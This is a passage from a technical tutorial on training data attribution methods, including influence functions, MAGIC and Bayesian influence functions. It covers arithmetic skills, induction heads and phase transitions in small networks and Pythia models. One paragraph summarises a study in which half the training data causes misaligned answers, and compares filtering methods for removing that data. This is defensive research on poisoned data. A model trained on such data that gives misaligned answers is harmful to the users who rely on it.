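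That drop calls for caution because the natural text contained only 177 positions to score, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for it. The result also depends on how one measures distance between parameter settings. Their main analysis scaled each displacement to the typical size of the weights concerned. When they instead used smaller displacements of the same absolute size for every parameter, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. Neither choice is obviously right. Because the correlations change this much with the distance measure, they can't yet support firm claims about which components carry a behaviour. The study also covers only one training run of one model.

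### What a rise in λ allows one to conclude

Suppose a bracket network's estimated λ rises between two checkpoints, with the same settings at both and chains that have levelled off. We can conclude that the data now constrain the network's parameters more tightly, so something about the solution has changed. The change could be that the network started to count, started to check nesting, or memorized some of its training strings. The estimate uses only the loss on the training strings, and that loss doesn't distinguish counting from nesting.

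Measuring a data-refined LLC on the missing strings, such as `))((`, also wouldn't show whether the network accepts or rejects them. With the KL divergence as the loss, the LLC would measure how tightly the parameters fix the network's answers to these strings, so a network that firmly accepts them and one that firmly rejects them could have the same value. Running the network on the strings and reading its labels shows which it does, with far less compute.

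Inferring from a flat curve that nothing happened is just as risky. The circuit in Pythia-1B grew in importance, but the count of constrained directions barely tracked that growth. A small heuristic in a large model may also change λ by less than the estimation error.

The curve is most useful when researchers don't yet have a heuristic in mind. If λ changes suddenly in one component but not in others, that is a good reason to save more checkpoints around that point, look for inputs on which the network's behaviour has changed, and ablate the component before and after the change.

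## Scoring training examples by their effect on a run

A change in the learning coefficient can show when a network changed, but not which training examples changed it. Training data attribution is the search for those examples. An attribution method scores each example by its influence on a chosen quantity f, which is how much f changes when the example gets slightly more or less weight in training. For a bracket network, f could be log p(accept) − log p(reject), averaged over strings like `))((`. A training string that raises f then pushes the network towards counting. f could also be the output of a single attention head, because the methods only need f to have a gradient.

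### Average effects and effects in one run

"Attribution" can refer to an example's average effect over fresh training runs or to its effect in one actual run. A model with a single parameter w shows how far apart these can be. Let its loss on an example x be ½(w − x)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient descent update is

w(t+1) = 0.9 w(t) + 0.1 x(t).

Every update shrinks the contribution of all earlier examples by a tenth. After ten updates, the last example has a weight of 0.1 in the final w, and the first has 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 0.039. If the order is random, an example is equally likely to land in each of the ten positions, so its average weight is 0.065.

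Suppose that w starts at 0, nine of the examples are 0 and one is 1. The final w is 0.039 if the 1 comes first and 0.1 if it comes last, compared with 0 if it is left out. Someone investigating a finished run in which the 1 came first should therefore attribute 0.039 to it, while someone deciding whether to include it in future runs, each with a new order, should expect an average effect of 0.065.

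Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express the difference as two parts of a prediction error. If f is the result of a run and f̂ is a prediction that uses only the data set, then

average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f,

where the averages and the variance are over random starting points and orders. Better methods can reduce the first part but not the variance. In the ten-step example, the standard deviation over positions is about 0.02, so even the best prediction, 0.065, is typically wrong by about that much. Fixing the starting point and the order removes the variance, and Ilyas and Engstrom call the resulting problem single-model attribution.

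### The classical influence function

The standard formula estimates the effect of reweighting a training example without retraining the model. It comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Let L(w) be the average of the loss ℓ(zᵢ, w) over n training examples, with its minimum at w*.

1. Give one example z extra weight ε, so that training minimizes L(w) + (ε/n) ℓ(z, w).
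2. At the new minimum w(ε), the gradient is zero: ∇L(w(ε)) + (ε/n) ∇ℓ(z, w(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate with respect to ε at ε = 0. The derivative of ∇L is the Hessian H, so H × dw/dε + (1/n) ∇ℓ(z, w*) = 0.
4. Solve for the change in the parameters: dw/dε = −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w*).
5. Multiply by the gradient of f: df/dε = −(1/n) ∇f(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w*).

Removing the example means setting ε to −1, which reverses the sign. The inverse Hessian amplifies the example's gradient in directions where the loss is fairly flat, because the parameters can move further in those directions before the loss on the other examples rises much.

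In the one-parameter model, H is 1 and the minimum is the mean of the ten examples, 0.1. The formula predicts that removing the 1 lowers w by 0.09. The minimum actually drops by 0.1. The prediction is slightly low because the formula treats the effect as linear in ε. It also doesn't depend on when the 1 appeared. In practice, researchers evaluate the formula at the parameters where training stopped. For the run in which the 1 came first, this gives a predicted drop of 0.096, about two and a half times the actual drop of 0.039.

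### Flat directions and unfinished training

Step 4 fails if the Hessian H has no inverse. The toy loss (ab − 1)² has curvatures of 4 and 0 at a = b = 1, so inverting H would require dividing by 0. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number δ to every curvature. The inverse then multiplies the part of a gradient along the flat direction by 1/δ, which is 100 for δ = 0.01 and 10 for δ = 0.1. The scores can therefore depend heavily on the researcher's choice of δ. Some curvatures may also be negative if training stopped away from a minimum, so many implementations replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that can't have negative curvature for the usual losses.

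Step 2 fails if training stopped before the gradient reached zero. Retraining without an example then changes the network partly because of the missing example and partly because of the extra training.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each problem matters. They split the gap between the formula and actual retraining into five parts:

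- the formula describes a change from the trained parameters, while retraining starts afresh
- damping keeps the parameters near where they were
- training was unfinished
- the formula is linear
- the computed inverse is only approximate

The first three accounted for most of the gap on every task the researchers tried. The other two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. They conclude that the formula is instead a good estimate of what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly the effect of removing an example from a trained network while keeping the network's parameters and its predictions on other examples close to what they were.

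That quantity is useful for finding mislabelled examples, but it is weak evidence of where a heuristic came from. Suppose a string helped push a bracket network towards counting early in training. The formula estimates how a small adjustment would change a network that already counts, so it can't show whether the network would have learned to count without the string.

### Approximating the curvature

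A Hessian is also too large to compute directly. Even the smallest bracket network, with about 53,000 parameters, has a Hessian of 2.8 billion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a widely used approximation, treats each layer separately. For a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, the weight gradient at one position is the product of a and the gradient g at the layer's output. K-FAC treats a and g as independent, so it can approximate the layer's curvature using two much smaller matrices, the averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries and the two small ones have a million each. Inverting the small matrices gives the inverse of the whole approximation.

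EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass through the training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used this approximation to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The approximation makes the calculation feasible but still relies on the classical formula's assumptions.

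### Checking scores against retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

1. Choose many random subsets of the training examples to remove.
2. For each subset, predict the change in f by adding up the scores of the removed examples.
3. Retrain without the subset and measure the actual change.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

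A perfect LDS is 1, and guessing gives about 0. The score depends on whether a method puts the subsets in the right order, so it can be high even if the predicted changes are all ten times too large. Because the subsets are random, a high LDS also doesn't guarantee that the method correctly predicts the effect of removing only the highest-scoring examples.

An LDS can describe an average over runs or a single run, depending on how the retraining is done. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, retrained on 100 subsets with at least five seeds each and averaged over the seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the seed and data order fixed, so their scores are not comparable with those of Bae, Lin and colleagues.

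The test requires retraining a model hundreds of times, which limits it to small models. In *Traceprop* (2026), Nautiyal found that a K-FAC-style correction raised the LDS from about 0.59 to 0.64 on a small transformer. With Pythia-160M, the measurements were too noisy to tell the methods apart.

### Methods that follow the updates

The alternative to the classical formula is to use the training run itself. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from the fact that one gradient step on an example z lowers the loss on a test example z′ by approximately the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients. It adds up these products over saved checkpoints:

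TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₖ ∇ℓ(z, wₖ) · ∇ℓ(z′, wₖ).

This needs neither a Hessian nor a finished run, but it does not account for how later updates alter the change. In the ten-step example, the same calculation at the step where each training example appears would give the first and last training examples equal weights of 0.1.

Unrolled attribution includes the later updates. If example z takes part in update s of a run with T updates, removing it from that update changes f by approximately

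ηₛ ∇f(w_T)ᵀ × (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) × ∇ℓ(z, wₛ).

Each factor in brackets describes how one later update changes a small displacement of the parameters. In the one-parameter model, every factor is 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, and multiplying by nine of them reduces the first example's weight from 0.1 to 0.039.

Doing this exactly requires the parameters at every update. To avoid storing them all, Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced SOURCE, which divides a run into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature have the same statistical behaviour throughout each segment. The long product of different matrices then reduces to powers of one matrix per segment. Using six checkpoints, they predicted the effects of retraining better than existing methods did, especially for unfinished runs and for training in several stages. The assumption is least plausible when a heuristic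 forms quickly within a segment, because the gradients and curvature are then changing.

MAGIC computes the exact derivative instead. It works backwards through the run:

1. Compute the derivative of f with respect to the final parameters. In the ten-step example, f is w itself and the derivative is 1.
2. Reload the batch and the parameters for the last update, and use the running derivative to calculate how the weight of each example in that batch affects f.
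3. Convert the running derivative into a derivative with respect to the parameters before the update. In the ten-step example, this multiplies it by 0.9.
4. Repeat for every earlier update, and add up the contributions of any example that appears more than once.

When the calculation reaches the first update in the ten-step example, the running derivative is 0.9⁹, or 0.387, and multiplying it by the learning rate gives 0.039. For optimizers such as Adam, the calculation also tracks the running averages that set the step sizes.

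When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC achieved an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On a fine-tuned Gemma-2B language model, MAGIC reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The scores fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because derivatives are less accurate for large changes.

Each choice of f needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, from 2026, presents a method meant to recover the scores for many test examples together. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and attributing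 only what follows, but the method then can't score the earliest data, which may be where a heuristic began.

### A test while a skill forms

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested whether MAGIC works while a network is acquiring a skill. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. The main 152-million-parameter run used equal parts of each. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, which state a problem and then list the result of each step; verbal procedures, which describe such a calculation in sentences; code traces, which write it as a short program; and primitive facts, which are separate operations such as 88 × 2 = 176.

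The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 problems in the missing order, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the sum by 3 to get 156. The larger model solved all 200 a third of the way through its run, while control models trained without arithmetic solved none.

Lee and colleagues scored blocks of 512 tokens by how each affected the loss on the test problems. Attribution through a full run of the smaller model failed because the running derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps. As a result, 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure is based on only 12 retrainings, so a modest real correlation remains possible, but these results are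 no reason to trust the scores.

Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues continued training the larger model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints, then repeated each continuation 48 times with a random 1% of the blocks removed.

| Stage | Starting step | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
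| Skill forming | 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

The LDS was lowest where the skill was just appearing. A simpler baseline, the dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint, had an LDS of only 0.21 and 0.13 on the two larger-model windows where Lee and colleagues tried it. It favoured arithmetic over web text, so its rankings looked sensible, but they predicted the results of retraining poorly.

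For the smaller model with batches of 256 blocks, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. The LDS was also low for small batches in some windows, but batch size and number of steps often varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

These windows were separate from the original run and used batches of 512 blocks instead of 64, a constant learning rate, and blocks that the original run had not yet reached. The scores therefore show which data could change the network at each stage, but not which of the original updates built the skill.

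### Blocks and families

An individual block's rank in one run barely predicted its rank in another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks with a different batch size, optimizer or damping setting, the rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09. Across seeds, they were between 0.00 and 0.08.

In principle, averaging single-run scores over many seeds gives the average effect of a block. But if the correlation between any two runs is 0.05, the shared part of the average is as large as the noise only after about 19 runs, which is a lot of compute to measure one block.

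The families were more consistent. In the first window, worked examples appeared 2.8 times as often as their share of the data would predict among the most helpful 5% of blocks, and 2.6 times as often among the most harmful 5%. For primitive facts, both figures were about 2.1. Web text was rare in both groups. So the network was sensitive to worked examples and primitive facts, but these figures don't show that either helped overall.

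To measure overall benefit, Lee and colleagues restarted from the "skill appearing" checkpoint, removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained for eight passes through the rest. They did this three times for each family and three times with random blocks.

| Blocks removed | Average problems solved, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
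| Random blocks | 148 |
| Web text | 163 |

Removing worked examples eliminated even the 17 correct answers the model started with. This is strong evidence that the test score depended on these examples, but they were also the only family written in the test's format, so the model may have lost the format, the ability to chain operations, or both.

The result for primitive facts is easier to interpret because they neither use that format nor chain operations. Removing any arithmetic family also lowered the share of arithmetic in the data from 50% to 43%, which could explain part of the drop. But removing code traces or verbal procedures lowered the share by the same amount and had a smaller effect. The gain from removing web text may simply reflect a higher share of arithmetic.

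Ranking the four arithmetic families by how much deleting each one hurt performance gave the same order as ranking them by their share of the most helpful blocks in the corresponding window. With only four families, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

In another of their experiments, two of the smaller models went through the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, one after training on code and the other after training on web text. The model trained on code solved 130 of the test problems, and the other solved 26. Attribution limited to the arithmetic phase gives no score to the earlier data, even though that data must account for much of the difference.

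### Why long windows fail

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues compared the scores from unrolled methods with the actual effect of removing an example from one update. They divided the errors into three kinds: a mismatch between the formula and the training procedure, the approximation in the formula itself, and small hardware effects such as rounding.

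The main mismatch was in the optimizer, because existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using its past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared how well each version's scores rank-correlated with the true effects.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
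|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from linearization. Removing an example slightly changes the parameters, which changes the gradients at every later update, and a first-order formula only approximates these changes. The error grows with the learning rate and with the number of updates between the example and the end of the window. On small image classifiers, the ranking of examples within a batch was almost perfect near the end of training, even at learning rates where the scores for early examples were inaccurate.

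This fits the pattern in *MathaMAGICal*, although Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC. Using an exact derivative removes the optimizer mismatch, but the predicted effect of removing whole blocks is still a linear estimate.

Deng and colleagues estimate the error for each example along the original run, without retraining. On small image classifiers, the rank correlation between the estimated and true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. They also give a guideline for selecting training data by its effect K steps later. A larger K captures more of an example's effects but accumulates more error. In one image classifier, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. These values are specific to that network, but the trend suggests choosing K and the learning rate together.

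### When high scores mislead

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, built a test in which they knew where a behaviour came from. They picked a grammatical pattern, such as the agreement in "The boy hurt himself", and removed every sentence containing it from the training data. Then they trained one GPT-2-type model on the full data and another on the reduced data. If only the first model preferred "himself" to "herself", it must have learned the preference from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should find them.

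The three methods tested, including K-FAC, found relevant sentences on average, but the top-ranked sentences did not always contain the pattern. The results varied with the pattern, the model's size and the method. A sentence without the pattern could still support the behaviour indirectly, so people can't judge the scores just by checking whether the top examples look right.

The evidence from interventions is less favourable to influence functions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they performed poorly in most of the settings tested. The paper attributes this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

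Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC scores to find fine-tuning examples that should affect how often four language models decline to answer unanswerable questions. The scores are meant to predict the effect of removing or reweighting examples, but deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, even with the data order fixed. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the behaviour more than rewriting random ones did, so the scores were still useful for choosing which examples to rewrite.

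Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained a model on 12,000 examples, half of which were known to cause misaligned answers. Removing the 6,000 examples with the highest EK-FAC scores reduced the rate of such answers from 18.7% to 12.2%, barely better than the 13.9% from removing 6,000 at random. A language model that read and rated the examples identified nearly all the bad ones, and removing the examples it flagged reduced the rate to zero.

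### Choosing a method, a window and a unit of data

The method should match the claim that the researcher wants to make.

| Purpose | Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find examples that a finished network still depends on | Influence function with EK-FAC | Final parameters and training data | Ignores when examples appeared |
| Get a rough picture of a long run | TracIn or SOURCE | Several checkpoints | TracIn ignores later updates; SOURCE assumes steady segments |
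| Measure effects within a short part of one run | MAGIC | Full optimizer state and exact data order | Fails over long windows; each f needs a new pass |
| Estimate average effects over fresh runs | Retraining without a group of examples, over several seeds | Enough compute to retrain | Too costly for single examples |

To trace a heuristic, the researcher should start the training window shortly before a continuous measure of the heuristic begins to change. If the claim is about the original run, the researcher should replay the original batches with the original optimizer state. No fixed window length is reliable, so the researcher should start with a short window, check the linear datamodeling score (LDS), and extend the window only while the LDS stays high. The scores apply only to that window, because an example's influence can change in size and even sign during training.

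The unit of data should be large enough for its effect to repeat across runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, that meant a family rather than a block. Redundancy among examples is another reason to work with groups. But a unit can also be too coarse. Methods usually score a document by its average loss over tokens, so many irrelevant tokens can hide the effect of a few important ones. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports better results from scoring tokens separately and combining the highest scores.

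In the bracket task, a researcher could take a network that learned to count and run MAGIC over a short window in which log p(accept) − log p(reject) rises on strings like `))((`. The networks are small enough to retrain hundreds of times, so computing an LDS is practical. If the highest-scoring strings tend to be short, for example, the researcher could remove short strings and compare the result with removing equally many random ones, keeping the same balance of nested and non-nested strings. Repeating this with new seeds would show whether short strings make networks more likely to learn to count in general or only did so in that run.

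## How an example's influence changes during training

A MAGIC score describes one short window of a training run, and each new window needs its own backward pass. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) describes a single checkpoint, so a researcher can compute it at successive checkpoints to see an example's influence grow, shrink or change sign. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the BIF to individual checkpoints of neural networks.

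### Influence as a covariance

The classical formula estimates how the trained parameters would shift if an example had more weight. The BIF measures how the average of f over the posterior would shift. If a training example z has weight b, the posterior weight of each parameter setting w contains the factor exp(−b ℓ(z, w)). Raising b therefore moves posterior weight away from settings where z has a high loss. Differentiating the average of f with respect to b gives

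BIF(z, f) = −Cov(ℓ(z, w), f(w)).

Suppose f is the loss on a test example. A positive covariance means that settings with a low loss on z also tend to have a low loss on the test example, so extra weight on z lowers the test loss. In that case z is helpful and its BIF is negative.

We can check the formula on the one-parameter model from the previous section, which has nine examples at 0 and one at 1. Its posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1. The covariance between the loss on the example at 1 and w is (0.1 − 1) × 0.1 = −0.09, so the BIF is 0.09, exactly what the classical formula gives.

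The BIF doesn't need an inverse Hessian because the spread of the posterior samples already reflects how far the parameters can move in each direction, which is what the inverse Hessian measures in the classical formula. In a completely flat direction the samples would drift without limit, so Kreer and colleagues use the local posterior from the estimator of λ, which pulls samples back toward the trained parameters with strength γ. They show that the leading term of the result is the classical formula with γ as the damping constant, which the researcher still has to choose.

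The covariance also includes effects that the classical formula leaves out. For example, if a network fits both z and the test example perfectly, both gradients are zero and so is the classical score, even though the two losses may still rise together when the parameters move.

To estimate the BIF, researchers run the same sampler they use to estimate λ and record the loss on every example of interest at each step. One set of samples gives the covariance between losses for every pair of examples, or every pair of tokens. Researchers often report the correlation instead, so that examples whose losses vary widely don't dominate.

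The covariance is defined whether or not the gradient is zero, so the BIF is meaningful at any checkpoint, although the sampler can fail there in the ways described earlier. For examples the run has not reached yet, the BIF measures the effect of adding the example to the training data with a small weight. A BIF score therefore measures how sensitive the network is at a checkpoint, not what an earlier update did to it.

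### Accuracy and cost

Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with EK-FAC on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, using 100 retrainings on random subsets. The two methods had similar linear datamodeling scores (LDS), with the BIF slightly ahead on small data sets and slightly behind on large ones. Both methods' scores varied substantially when they repeated the whole experiment with new seeds. Kreer and colleagues concluded that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

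The BIF did worse on language. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text, the BIF had an LDS of 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for a plain dot product of gradients. The standard deviations were between 0.11 and 0.13, so the ranking is uncertain, but 0.11 was the BIF's best result from a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampling and expect better samplers to close it.

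How long each method takes depends on the size of the model and the number of examples. EK-FAC has to fit its approximation of the curvature before it can score any examples, which takes longer for larger networks. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF on the image classifier, but the BIF was about 100 times faster on the largest Pythia models tested, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. The BIF needs the loss on every example at every sampling step, so it slows down when there are many examples to score. The conference slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026) list about 50 million tokens and 3 billion parameters as its current limits.

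### Influence during a phase transition

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used singular learning theory to predict when influence should change, in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. During a phase transition, the posterior is split between two kinds of solution, called phases. Let p be the weight on the old phase and 1 − p the weight on the new one. For two examples i and j, let aᵢ and aⱼ be their average losses in the old phase, and bᵢ and bⱼ those in the new phase. Let C_old and C_new be the covariances between the two examples' losses within each phase.

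1. The average of the product ℓᵢℓⱼ is p(C_old + aᵢaⱼ) + (1 − p)(C_new + bᵢbⱼ).
2. The product of the averages is (p aᵢ + (1 − p) bᵢ) × (p aⱼ + (1 − p) bⱼ).
3. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = p C_old + (1 − p) C_new + p(1 − p)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ).

The terms with C_old and C_new are the within-phase part. The last term is the between-phase part, which is nonzero only when both phases have posterior weight. If both losses are 1.0 lower in the new phase, the between-phase part is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.25 when the posterior is evenly split and 0.0475 when the split is 95 to 5.

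Now suppose one loss falls by 1.0 and the other rises by 1.0. The between-phase part keeps its size but becomes negative. The table adds a within-phase covariance of 0.1 in both phases.

| Weight on the old phase | Covariance if both losses fall | Covariance if one falls and one rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1475 | 0.0525 |
| 0.75 | 0.2875 | −0.0875 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.1475 | 0.0525 |

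In the last column, example i helps with example j before the transition, hurts in the middle and helps again afterwards. The sign of the influence can also change permanently if C_old and C_new have opposite signs. Because the between-phase part is largest for examples whose losses differ most between the phases, Lee and colleagues argue that a peak in influence identifies the examples that characterize the transition.

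The bracket task is an awkward case for this argument because the loss on an ordinary training string hardly changes when the posterior moves from counting to nesting. If the loss on `))((` changes by 10 and the loss on the training string changes by 0.001, the between-phase part is only 0.0025 when the posterior is evenly split between the two solutions. We should expect a large peak between two of the omitted strings, but neither was in the training data.

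The formula describes a posterior that covers both phases, but the sampler used to estimate it stays near one checkpoint and may sample only one of them. A measured peak could therefore come from changes within a phase. The theory also concerns Bayesian learning, which gradient descent may not follow, so its predictions need testing on actual training runs.

### Dogs and sparrows

Lee and colleagues first tested the predictions on a network small enough to retrain many times. It has two layers of matrix multiplications and learns the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Saxe and colleagues had already shown that such a network learns broad distinctions first. It separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then one mammal from another.

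While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the "dog" example helped it learn "sparrow" but hindered it from learning "pine". Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the "dog" example hindered it from learning "sparrow".

A simplified version with three features (moves, has fur, has feathers) shows why. The targets are (1, 1, 0) for the dog and (1, 0, 1) for the sparrow. If the network starts by predicting zeros, these are also the errors it has to correct, and their dot product is 1. An update on the dog then also reduces the sparrow's error, as long as the network represents the two animals similarly. Later, the network predicts the average of the two targets, (1, ½, ½), for both animals. The remaining errors are (0, ½, −½) for the dog and (0, −½, ½) for the sparrow, with a dot product of −½. An update on the dog now increases the sparrow's error by raising its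 predicted value for fur and lowering the one for feathers.

The BIF, an exact mathematical analysis of the network and leave-one-out retraining all gave similar curves of influence over time. In the retraining, Lee and colleagues left one object out of the whole run and compared the losses on the other objects at each step with those in the original run. The agreement is weaker evidence for the BIF than it looks, because they showed the BIF results for the sampler settings that best matched the retraining. But the mathematical analysis and the retraining didn't depend on those settings, and both show the sign change. The classical formula with damping showed similar changes when computed at successive points in training.

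Lee and colleagues then removed "dog" for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. Removing it around pass 3,000 raised the loss on "cat" the most, while removing it around pass 6,000 lowered that loss the most. These times matched the extremes in the measured influence. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier than for "cat", as expected if the network learns what all animals share before it learns what mammals share. The experiment measured the loss only during each removal, so it doesn't show how long the effects lasted.

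A similar mixture of broad and fine distinctions may explain why two methods disagreed in work by Kreer and colleagues. For a picture of a lemon, the BIF scored pictures of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right, because oranges help a network recognize fruit but make it harder to tell one fruit from another, and the sampler settings may determine which effect the BIF measures. If so, the sign of a score can depend on the settings as well as on when in training it is measured.

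### Induction and delimiters in Pythia

For language models, Lee and colleagues sorted tokens into classes by their role in the text. The classes included parts of words, opening and closing delimiters such as brackets, and induction tokens, which follow the same token as they did earlier in the text. At successive checkpoints of Pythia-14M, they averaged the normalized BIF over all pairs of tokens from two classes, excluding pairs of identical tokens.

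Induction tokens began to help one another around step 128. The effect strengthened until about step 30,000 and then weakened. Tigges and colleagues had earlier found a similar rise and decline in the induction circuit. Opening and closing delimiters helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed as the model learned to distinguish them.

The delimiter result also shows that averaging over a broad class can hide differences within it. Lee and colleagues separated the delimiters by type and found that, for curly, square and angle brackets but not parentheses, opening and closing brackets of the same type came to help each other, whereas the average over all delimiters had the opposite sign.

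The public checkpoints were too far apart to show in detail when induction formed, so Lee and colleagues trained their own Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. They measured the BIF on sequences of random tokens that repeat halfway through. Different sequences shared no tokens, so similar wording couldn't explain any influence between them. As induction heads formed, the influence between the second halves of different sequences, where the tokens repeat, rose sharply, while the influence between the first halves did not. The heads' induction scores, which measure how strongly they perform induction, started to rise just before the influence did, so the BIF confirmed the change but didn't predict it.

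These Pythia experiments involved no retraining, so they show that influence and structure change together, but not that particular tokens built the structure. They also used the same size of model for which the BIF poorly predicted the effects of retraining. Averages over many token pairs may be more reliable than individual scores, but the retraining test did not check that.

Comparing the height of a curve at two checkpoints is also risky. Luo and colleagues used the BIF to study rewritten fine-tuning examples, and they warn that scores from different checkpoints can't be compared directly because the local posterior changes. At each checkpoint, they compared the original and rewritten versions of each response using the same samples, then checked whether the difference lasted. The rewritten responses scored higher throughout fine-tuning. In a bracket network, one could compare short and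 long strings the same way.

### Extra weight before and during circuit formation

To test whether timing matters in a language model, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on the Pile for 15,000 steps. In each of several runs, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for one 500-step period. Every run used the same starting parameters and data order.

Without extra weight, induction heads formed around step 7,000. Extra weight during the earliest periods delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming. Extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 had little effect on the timing, though the induction score stayed high for longer after its peak. Extra weight in later periods sped up formation. When it started at step 4,000 or 5,000, the induction score rose sharply within that period, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

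The BIF in the unmodified run fitted this pattern. It fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and faster afterwards, which means that the amount induction tokens helped one another was growing faster when the extra weight began to have an effect.

This is the best evidence that the same data can have opposite effects at different times in a language model's training, because it comes from an intervention. It also fits the two-head structure of the induction circuit. Before the first head exists, extra weight on induction tokens may push the network towards another way of predicting them.

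However, Lee and colleagues report results for only one seed, so we don't know how much the timing would vary between seeds. They also used a control run with no extra weight. A run with extra weight on other tokens would show whether the early delay was specific to induction or a general result of disturbing the network at that stage.

### Influence over a whole pretraining run

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) found changes in influence with a different measure that doesn't use the posterior. Each example's score is how much its update reduced the squared distance between the model's parameters and the final parameters of the run. For a single parameter that ends at 1, an update from 0 to 0.1 reduces the squared distance from 1 to 0.81, so the example's score is 0.19.

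They applied this to 18 configurations of Pythia, including runs with new seeds. Text about literature moved the models towards their final parameters more strongly early in training, and text about science and technology did so later. During most of the first 70,000 steps of training the 1.4-billion-parameter model, no more than about 1% of examples pushed it away from its final parameters. Near the end of training, 8 to 10% did.

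Nishida and colleagues avoided retraining by approximating each update from the nearest saved checkpoint and assuming plain gradient descent. In Pythia-70M, the approximate scores correlated at 0.95 with the exact ones late in training but only 0.62 early on, so the early part of the pattern is less certain. The measure also combines everything the model learns, so it is more useful for describing a training run than for tracing one heuristic.

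*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) takes a third approach, using the unrolled formula from the previous section to estimate the effect of removing an example from a single update. By this measure, data from early and late in training affect the final model more than data from the middle. Nishida and colleagues, however, found that average movement towards the final parameters was greatest in the middle. Both results can be true, because an update may move the model a long way towards its final parameters and still be dispensable if later updates would have made up for its absence.

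### Putting the date in the claim

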